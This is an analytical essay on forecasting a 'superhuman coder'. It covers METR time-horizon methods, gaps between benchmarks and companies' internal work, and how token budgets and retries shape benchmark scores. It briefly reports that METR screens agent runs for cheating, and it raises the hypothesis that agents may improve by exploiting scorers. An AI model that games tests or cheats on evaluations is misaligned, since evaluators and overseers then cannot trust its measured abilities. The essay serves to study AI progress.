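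How bad the result is also depends on how often METR's staff would find a human colleague's proposal useful, since researchers discard many of their own ideas too. It depends on the number of designs as well. If the staff had scored 20 and found none useful, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The evaluation-design task has limited bearing on the superhuman coder, because deciding what to test is closer to choosing experiments, which is not part of the coder's job. The task of scoring arguments could matter more. If a model could reliably judge work that no program can check, developers could use it as the scorer, both to select the best of several attempts and to train other models. The models' poor results suggest that they can't yet do this well, at least for conceptual arguments.

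Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. That is a particular problem for this forecast, because the feedback gap concerns progress on those tasks.

### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how agents perform on their own employees' work, which often has no ready-made scorer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

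In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Missing feedback does not obviously explain this difference, because engineers can usually measure whether inference code is fast and gives the right output, while someone checking a training run often has to judge whether an odd-looking curve matters. Agents may fail at inference coding simply because it is hard.

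In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares the companies' figures with benchmark results. He estimates that, for the same models, 80% time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade them.

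Naam also gives a much larger ratio for the best models available on 1 September 2026. He puts their benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure must be about 12 minutes. The ratio of 133 is probably too high. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours in November, but at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best models' 80% horizon is 4.5 to 7 hours, or roughly 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That agrees with Naam's comparison of the same models.

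A ratio of this size need not mean that agents are 30 times worse at ordinary work, because some real tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. An employee may ask for something that can't be done, or describe it so badly that nobody could deliver it. Agents fail such tasks however short they are, and a few of these failures have a large effect on an 80% horizon. The table assumes a logistic curve on which the 80% horizon is normally one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

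| Share of tasks that fail at any length | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon exists | 1.8 |

OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of this explanation. A curve through 46% success at two to four hours and 80% success at 12 minutes gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is about 11 times the 12-minute 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Unavoidable failures on about 12% of tasks would account for the larger ratio, but they would shorten the 50% horizon by only a little over a quarter. OpenAI's 50% horizon is about one-twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured, so something else must explain most of that difference.

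Missing feedback may explain the difference in 50% horizons, but so may how people's working time is counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and Lifland and Jurkovic cite a finding that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to resolve issues in METR's code. If OpenAI's figures refer to employees who already know the project, a task that counts as two hours at OpenAI might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, which alone could explain the difference. Familiarity should matter less on long projects, where a newcomer has time to learn, so it would probably not explain a similar difference on month-long tasks.

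Naam finds that the difference is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends suggest. If that continues, adding a fixed number of months will not be enough. Four months is a short period, though, and OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks get harder as agents improve, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

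### Reasons to expect a small gap

Lifland argues that the gap is small because tests can't cover every decision in a month-long project. An engineer still has to choose a design, divide up the work, notice when an approach is failing and track down errors whose cause no test identifies. An AI that completes such projects 80% of the time must already do most of this without outside help. Vague projects require many of the same skills, so Lifland estimates that only 10% to 50% of the distance remains.

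AI research offers more automatic feedback than most professions. A training run produces a measure of prediction error, and a program's speed and memory use are easy to record. RE-Bench tasks have scorers largely because engineers in this field try to improve numbers like these. Much of the work that depends on taste falls outside the definition of a superhuman coder. A company can also ask its engineers to write better instructions and tests if that lets agents do the rest.

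But Lifland has doubts about his own argument. He writes that progress on easily checked benchmarks has repeatedly surprised him and others, while its effect on real work has been smaller than he would have expected. AIs might continue to improve on checkable tasks largely by trying many things and keeping what works, which would help them little when they can't tell what works. He also worries that he underestimates work that is hard to describe as tasks.

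His doubts and the case for transfer lead to different predictions. If skills transfer well, agents' success on unscored work should follow their success on scored work after a steady delay. If agents mainly exploit the scorer, their results should improve faster on scored work than on unscored work. The messiness results and the improvement in evaluation design fit a steady delay, while Naam's comparison suggests a growing one. None of this evidence comes from following the same agents over several years on tasks that differ only in whether a scorer is available.

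### Whether the allowance is large enough

Jurkovic's figure of 3 months looks too small. His own steps give 6 to 12 months, and his reading of the messiness results gives 7 to 15 months before subtracting anything for skills gained along the way.

The other two figures are harder to judge, because the company data combine the effect of missing feedback with those of large codebases, specialised work and all the other differences between a benchmark and a job. It is better to compare those data with the sum of each forecaster's gaps for all of these, leaving out task length and cost. That sum is about 11 months for Jurkovic, 18 for Lifland and 48 for FutureSearch. An 80% horizon that is 22 to 34 times shorter inside a company is 4.5 to 5 doublings behind, which is 16 to 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 20 to 23 months at the forecasters' median of 4.5 months.

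Lifland's total is close to these figures, Jurkovic's is well below them, and FutureSearch's is more than twice as high. The comparison favours the sceptics in some ways, because it makes no deduction for impossible tasks, employees' familiarity with their projects or skills that agents will gain later. But if the delay is growing, today's figures are too low for month-long projects.

The size of the feedback gap on its own is therefore still unknown. Lifland's estimate of 6 months is right only if an AI has covered nearly four-fifths of the distance before it reaches this gap, and nobody has tested that. An evaluator could test it by giving agents the same long projects twice, once with clear instructions and tests and once with only a vague description, and having people judge both sets of results. If the difference shrinks as agents become able to handle longer projects, the large deductions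 are justified, but if it stays the same, FutureSearch's figure will be closer to correct.

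## How time horizons are measured and set as milestones

AI 2027's other method extends the time-horizon trend. The forecaster picks one number, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, instead of listing gaps separately. That number has to account for missing feedback, large codebases and every other difference between METR's tasks and a company's work. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Which estimate is closer to correct depends on what METR counts as success and whose working hours it uses.

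### Running the agents

METR begins by choosing a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the result of each action to it. The staff try a new model on a small development set of tasks to find a scaffold that suits it and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model with that scaffold on a separate, larger test set, so they can't tune the scaffold to the test tasks.

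The agent attempts each test task in six independent runs, each with a limit on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task in the original work. METR averages the results, so an agent that solves a task in two of six runs has a 33% success rate on it. Under best-of-k scoring, which counts only the best run, the agent would get full credit.

According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its average success rate was about half. If a perfect scorer had picked the best run on each task, GPT-5 would have passed about two-thirds of them. A similar gain at other task lengths would have roughly doubled its time horizon.

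After the runs, METR looks for cheating. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens, because a run that stops when the budget runs out is weak evidence of what the agent could have done. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't test every notable model. Its public list, last updated in May 2026, had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The longest horizon on record can therefore be shorter than that of the best model available at the time.

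The scaffold has some effect on the measured horizon. When METR replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. With Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of the difference between the systems was noise, but o3 and the older GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria. On a later set of tasks, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons with either system.

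### From scores to a horizon

Many of METR's tasks have a clear right answer, so a run either passes or fails. RE-Bench tasks produce a score instead, which Kwa and colleagues convert to a pass or fail by comparing it with the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. They rate every RE-Bench task as eight hours long.

This pass mark represents an ordinary expert's work, so it is much lower than saturation, which represents the best human's. An agent could pass all seven RE-Bench tasks every time and still average far below 1.5, so "matches people on eight-hour tasks" means different things in AI 2027's two methods.

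For most other tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at the task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore affects the result less than they would with an ordinary average.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

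p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is its 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family, so nine tasks from one family count as much as three unrelated ones.

The formula is easier to use when written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds equals β(ln h − ln t), so it falls by the same amount each time the task length is multiplied by a given factor. The table gives invented results for one agent.

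| Human time | Success rate | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 1.8 |
| 1 hour | 65% | 0.6 |
| 4 hours | 35% | −0.6 |
| 16 hours | 14% | −1.8 |

The last column falls by 1.2 each time the task length quadruples. It reaches zero at two hours, which is halfway between one and four hours on a logarithmic scale. Zero means even odds, so this agent's 50% horizon is two hours.

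An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The agent reaches those odds on tasks about a fifth as long as a two-hour task, so its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

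### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If it fell twice as fast in the example, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 54 minutes.

An agent's success rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer for two reasons. The agent may be inconsistent, solving a task in one run and failing it in the next. Or tasks of the same length may differ widely in difficulty, so that the agent reliably solves some long tasks and reliably fails some short ones. GPT-5's results suggest that differences between tasks matter more, at least near its 50% horizon, where it got the same result in every run on about two-thirds of tasks.

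An agent with an 80% horizon of 24 minutes may therefore fail nearly every time on a fifth of tasks of that length, rather than failing one run in five at random. A company could work around this by learning which tasks to leave to people. But a superhuman coder must do any coding task that the best engineer can, so it can't skip the hard fifth. This is a good reason for Lifland and Jurkovic to use the 80% horizon, and arguably a reason to require a success rate above 80%.

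Horizons at very high reliability would be extremely short. On the example curve, the 99% horizon is roughly 35 seconds, about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The choice between 50% and 80% success thresholds has little effect on the measured pace of progress. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore delays near and distant milestones by about the same amount.

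### Whose working time

METR times people who have, on average, about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.

People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, the software task set that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time is therefore doing about as well as the people did, though perhaps not on the same tasks. METR calculates task lengths from successful attempts alone, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

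A larger bias comes from the participants' unfamiliarity with the projects, which made contractors 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers on a small set of issues in METR's own code. Kwa and colleagues found that the agents' success rates on those issues matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

A horizon therefore overstates an AI's ability if the reader takes it as hours of an experienced employee's work. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon on METR's scale equals 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. The forecast is about replacing engineers who know their company's code, so the maintainers are the better comparison.

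The agents were also new to the code, but a company can give its agents design documents and past discussions, or train them on its own code. METR withholds this help in its tests, so the results may understate what an agent could do inside a company. How far this offsets the human times, which favor the AI, depends on how well agents use background material.

Familiarity with the code can also change the apparent speed of progress. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, where the task times are estimates for someone who already knows the code, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the SWE-bench estimates may understate a newcomer's time most on the easier tasks.

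Suppose a task that takes a newcomer one hour takes an insider one-eighteenth as long, while a task that takes a newcomer eight hours takes an insider one-fifth as long. If an agent's horizon rises from one hour to eight on the newcomer's scale, it doubles three times. On the insider's scale, it rises from about 3 minutes to 96, which is nearly five doublings. A forecaster who switches to insiders' hours should therefore start from a shorter horizon but may also need to assume a faster trend.

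### The horizon a superhuman coder needs

Lifland and Jurkovic had to choose a required horizon far beyond anything METR had measured. Lifland first estimated the horizon an AI would need on real work, based on how long the best people would take under strong incentives. He then converted this to the horizon it would need on an extended version of METR's tasks, timed as METR times them. Jurkovic's figure is also for METR's tasks, so it has to include any allowance for the difference between those tasks and real work. All the figures are in working time, at about 2,000 hours a year.

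| | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, real work | 6 months | 1 week to 12 years |
| Lifland, METR's tasks | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Jurkovic, METR's tasks | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |

Lifland's correction for realism is the difference between six months and ten years, a factor of 20. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take more than a year and a half at a constant four and a half months each.

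The factor of 20 covers both the change of tasks and the change of people. If the best people were as much faster than METR's contractors as the maintainers were, that speed difference alone would account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of 1.1 to 4 for vague instructions, missing tests and large codebases. The lower end of that remainder seems too small. But familiarity should matter less on a six-month project, so the difference in tasks can probably account for more of the 20.

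Lifland's intervals suggest that he expects the correction to grow with the length of the project. The correction is a factor of about 4 at the low end (from one week to one month) and 100 at the high end (from 12 years to 1,200). This makes sense if long benchmark tasks leave out more of what makes real projects hard than short ones do. Naam's ratio of 33 between benchmark-based and internal horizons at OpenAI is larger than Lifland's 20, but it comes from tasks that take minutes, where an employee's familiarity with the code probably makes the most difference.

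A ten-year task on METR's scale is best understood as a level of difficulty, reached by extrapolation. METR counts something as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Under that definition, few coding projects would keep one person busy for ten years, and no one will time a contractor for that long.

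An evaluator would have trouble confirming that an AI had reached that level. On a curve with the usual slope, an agent with an 80% horizon of ten years would succeed on 99.6% of month-long tasks, and one with an 80% horizon of one year would succeed on about 97%. Telling the two agents apart would take well over a hundred month-long tasks, all free of errors that could make a good solution fail. Long before then, an AI company would probably have better evidence from its own work.

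Jurkovic's month and a half is easier to test but looks too short next to his other estimates. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, he and Lifland require an AI to complete month-long projects, timed with top experts, before it crosses further gaps such as large codebases and missing feedback. Jurkovic's estimates for those later gaps, excluding cost and speed, add up to about 11 months. At four and a half months per doubling, that is equivalent to a required horizon about five times longer. A one-month requirement would become about five months on METR's scale, and longer after adjusting for the contractors' slower pace.

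The same calculation for Lifland converts 18 months of gaps into a factor of about 15, close to his figure of 20. His two methods therefore make about the same allowance for realism, but both allowances rest largely on his judgement, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

A reasonable argument for a shorter requirement is that engineers divide most long projects into parts that take days or weeks, and an AI that reliably handles the parts may be able to handle the whole. Lifland and Jurkovic also suggest that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. If the same is true for AI, later doublings of the time horizon will come faster, and the choice between requiring a month and a half and requiring ten years will matter less. They add that it may not be true for AI, which has so far relied more on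 knowledge than on general reasoning to solve tasks.

Both forecasters require the AI to be at least as fast and cheap as people when it reaches the horizon, and then add a median of four months for making it 30 times faster and cheaper. The Automated Coder milestone doesn't require thirtyfold speed, so a forecast of it has less need for the extra months. But anyone who forecasts it from time horizons still has to decide what horizon on METR's tasks would be enough, and make the same conversion from benchmark tasks to real work.

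### Longer tasks and newer measurements

METR's original task set had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more. As agents improved, the set ran out of tasks they were likely to fail, so METR could no longer tell how long their horizons were. In early 2026 it introduced a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. These revisions brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31.

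The revision changed the estimates for older and newer models in opposite directions. The figures are 50% horizons in minutes.

| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models were the same, and METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Since the figures fell for old models and rose for new ones, progress looks faster, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who extends the trend over ten doublings would get a date about 11 months earlier from the new set.

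The additional tasks narrowed the margins of error, but they were still large. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its published figures.

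Agents soon became too capable for this task set as well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). She considered her forecast much too conservative but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there were few very long tasks and many of their completion times were guesses. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

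In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27-hour horizons on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) equates the longest tasks with about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

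Faisal notes that most human times in the new set are estimates. If every estimate were twice the true time, horizons would also be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If longer tasks were overestimated by a larger factor than shorter ones, the doubling time would be too short and progress would look faster than it is.

The November horizon also doesn't fit well with the earlier ones. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models should have passed 40 hours by the autumn. The measured horizon was 27 hours, only a little above Cotra's supposedly conservative forecast. Perhaps the 12-hour estimate was too high, which is easily possible given its wide interval. The new tasks may also be harder than old ones of the same nominal length, which would give the same model a shorter horizon on them.

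This affects how far models still are from a superhuman coder. If the best models' 80% horizon is 4.5 to 7 hours, as the usual ratio implies, they would need five or six more doublings to reach Jurkovic's requirement and about 12 to reach Lifland's, compared with 10 and 16 when the forecast came out. But Lifland set his ten-year requirement for an extension of METR's older tasks. If the new tasks are harder for their length, and so closer to real work, they need a smaller correction than a factor of 20. For example, if the same model's horizon were half as long on the new tasks, the equivalent requirement would be about five years.

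## Token budgets, retries and measured progress

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to a solution. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined 61 published sources of scores on seven benchmarks and found that 42 did not report the token limit. If the limits were often too low, forecasters who extrapolate from these scores start from too low a point and may also misjudge the pace of progress.

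Tight token budgets once had little effect on agents' measured performance. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, older agents soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost. Since November 2025, new models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, at least in cybersecurity.

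### Capability curves

A capability curve plots an agent's score against the number of tokens it has used. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on each of ten tasks, with a limit of 16 million tokens per run. Six runs succeed, using between half a million and 16 million tokens each.

| Token budget (millions) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

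With a cap of 2 million tokens, the evaluator would have reported 30%, half of what the agent scores with 16 million. The evaluator could have suspected that 30% understated the agent's ability, because the last doubling of the budget had added ten points. When the score is still rising at the cap, the reported result is a lower bound on what the agent would achieve with more tokens.

In this example, every doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points. AISI found roughly this pattern in its cybersecurity tests. Each equal gain requires more tokens than the last. The first extra ten points take half a million tokens per run, and the last ten take 8 million.

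A flat curve is harder to interpret. The agent may have reached the limit of its ability, but it may also have stopped early, hit a time limit or lost important information when its working memory filled up. In any of the last three cases, a different scaffold might make the curve rise again.

### Benchmarks that spend little on AI labour

Joel Becker and a METR colleague argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that many benchmarks don't let AIs do enough work. They consider a token budget adequate if the agent can keep spending tokens until its score stops rising. For readers who care about cost, they suggest letting the agent spend more than a person would on the same task.

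The main example is RE-Bench. The researchers who collected the first results thought the agents of 2024 were so clumsy that their scores would soon level off. Scores within a single attempt did level off, but the best score across attempts kept rising as the number of attempts grew. Becker notes that a scaffold could use a large token budget to reach a high score by running many short attempts in sequence and keeping the best solution. The scaffold would have to be able to score solutions freely, so a forecaster can't assume the same gain for work without a scorer.

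On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, each task would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. Becker thinks recent models might solve nearly everything if they could spend as much as a person would be paid. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, people with doctoral-level training scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The early-2025 agents stopped improving after a few hours, so more time would have helped them little. Becker expects models from April 2026 to make better use of the extra time.

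In PostTrainBench, agents get ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a language model, but several stop after two to four hours. Longer runs tend to score higher, though this may be partly because better agents keep working for longer. Raising the limit would not help agents that stop early. They might need a scaffold that prompts them to continue.

Apart from RE-Bench, these examples are mostly predictions about what agents would do with more resources. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured what agents did when given more.

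### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without. When a conversation grew too long for a model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the run could continue.

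The budgets count every token a model reads or writes. Because an agent rereads much of the conversation at each step, its token use grows faster than the number of steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software, the researchers estimate that 50 steps use about 473,000 tokens and 250 steps use about 16 million.

The table compares scores at a typical published budget with scores at the study's own, larger cap. Published budgets vary widely for the two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, and the table uses the top of the range. The last column gives the average gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

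| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

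The similarly small gains on the two software benchmarks came from different budget increases. On TerminalBench, the budget grew by only 37%, so 1.3 points is a fairly large gain, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and the scores hardly moved.

Models differed widely on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around each average. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, so a single problem accounts for about eight points.

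AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a larger gain on the same two software benchmarks than the small gains in the June figures, but it starts from a lower budget. Performance improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The June figures start at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, where agents have already made most of their gains. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two budget ranges don't overlap.

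AISI doesn't make clear whether the 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. Agents solved about two-thirds of the tasks on both benchmarks at the highest budgets. If they scored close to that at 10 million tokens, a gain of 25 percentage points implies a score of about 41% at 1 million, while a relative gain of 25% implies about 53%. The gain was therefore between 13 and 25 points, much more than scores on either benchmark rose beyond its typical budget.

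A budget of 1 million tokens isn't unusual for software tests. TerminalBench's published rules limit time instead of tokens, with limits from ten minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. The 7.3 million token figure corresponds to the longest limit, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Many published TerminalBench scores therefore probably come from the steep part of the curve, where extra tokens still raise scores quickly, while SWE-Bench Pro scores with a 250-step limit come from the flat part.

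McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI results in cybersecurity. One set consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

### Several submissions, with and without feedback

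Most benchmarks accept one answer per run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 and encouraged the agent to refine its answer or try another approach after each submission. In half the runs, they told the agent whether its answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other half, they told it only that the answer had been saved.

The table gives the increase, in percentage points, from the agent's first submission to its best result.

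| Benchmark | Average | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it helped raise agents' scores from about a quarter of the questions to about half. Feedback lets an agent rule out a wrong answer and keep looking, when it would otherwise tend to settle on that answer. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions, which agents could have solved by trying every option. Feedback also made a statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

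People who put hard academic questions to an AI usually don't have the answers, so the 25.2-point gain from feedback is a poor guide to what they can expect. Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, as best-of-k with a perfect judge. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the agent later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted. A small pilot suggests that a language model could choose among the submissions well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

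SWE-Bench Pro was an exception because agents that found a correct solution kept it. A company without a scorer could therefore expect most of the 12.7-point gain just by asking the agent to reconsider its work, and a scorer would add only about three more points. This result is encouraging for coding without supplied feedback, but it addresses only part of the feedback gap in AI 2027's forecast, because SWE-Bench Pro tasks have a goal that a program can test.

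The agents made 90% of their gains within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, they needed 14 without feedback and five with it.

How the runs ended helps explain why some curves flatten. To save tokens, the researchers stopped a run when another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended this way and 8% used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third used up their tokens. More tokens alone would do little for an agent that keeps giving the same answer, though some of the stopped runs might have found a new approach later.

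### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can also divide a large budget among several independent runs and count a success if any run succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth each. At the highest budgets, splitting added 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 6 on TerminalBench and 3 each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

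Software tasks gain less from splitting the token budget across several runs because an agent may spend millions of tokens reading code and running tests before it makes progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. A forecaster who sees little benefit from repeated attempts at a small budget might see more at a large one.

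Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. If RE-Bench follows the same pattern, best-of-k raises the scores of older agents more than those of newer ones, so the trend in best-of-k scores understates how fast single attempts are improving. Lifland and Jurkovic's saturation forecast uses best-of-k scores throughout, so it could underestimate that pace while overestimating each model's level. However, none of the five benchmarks closely resembles RE-Bench, and McFadyen and colleagues compared only six models.

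### How a cap changes the trend

A token cap changes the slope of the time-horizon trend only if it shortens some models' horizons more than others'. Newer models usually lose more because they can do longer tasks, which need more tokens.

AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to a power of the human completion time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A ten-hour task therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

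AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. From a minute to an hour, the token count rises roughly a thousandfold while the task gets only 60 times longer, a much steeper rise than the exponents imply. The exponents may themselves be too high. Agents solve short tasks more often than long ones, so they have more chances to solve a short task with unusually few tokens, which lowers the minimum for short tasks.

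As a simplified example of how a token cap affects the trend, suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and each has twice the horizon of the last when it gets enough tokens. Suppose also that an hour-long task takes at least a million tokens and that longer tasks take proportionally more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, no agent can finish a task longer than 2.5 hours.

| Months since first release | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
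|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon with ample tokens (hours) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Horizon with the cap (hours) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With ample tokens, the horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster who used the first and last results under a token cap would calculate a doubling time of about seven months, and one who used only the most recent capped results would conclude that progress had stopped. Real tasks of the same length need very different numbers of tokens, so in practice the capped trend would flatten gradually. Once the cap is the main obstacle, most of the measured progress comes from models that need fewer tokens for the same work.

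AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million on its capture-the-flag tasks increased the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The larger budget also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months. Over a year, the difference is about one and a half doublings, so a model released at the end of the year would have to gain about three times as much from the larger budget as one released at the start. For example, if the larger budget made the newest model's horizon seven times longer, it would have made the year-old model's only about 2.4 times longer. This is a rough check, because the 4.7-month estimate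 covers a longer period and leaves out the latest models.

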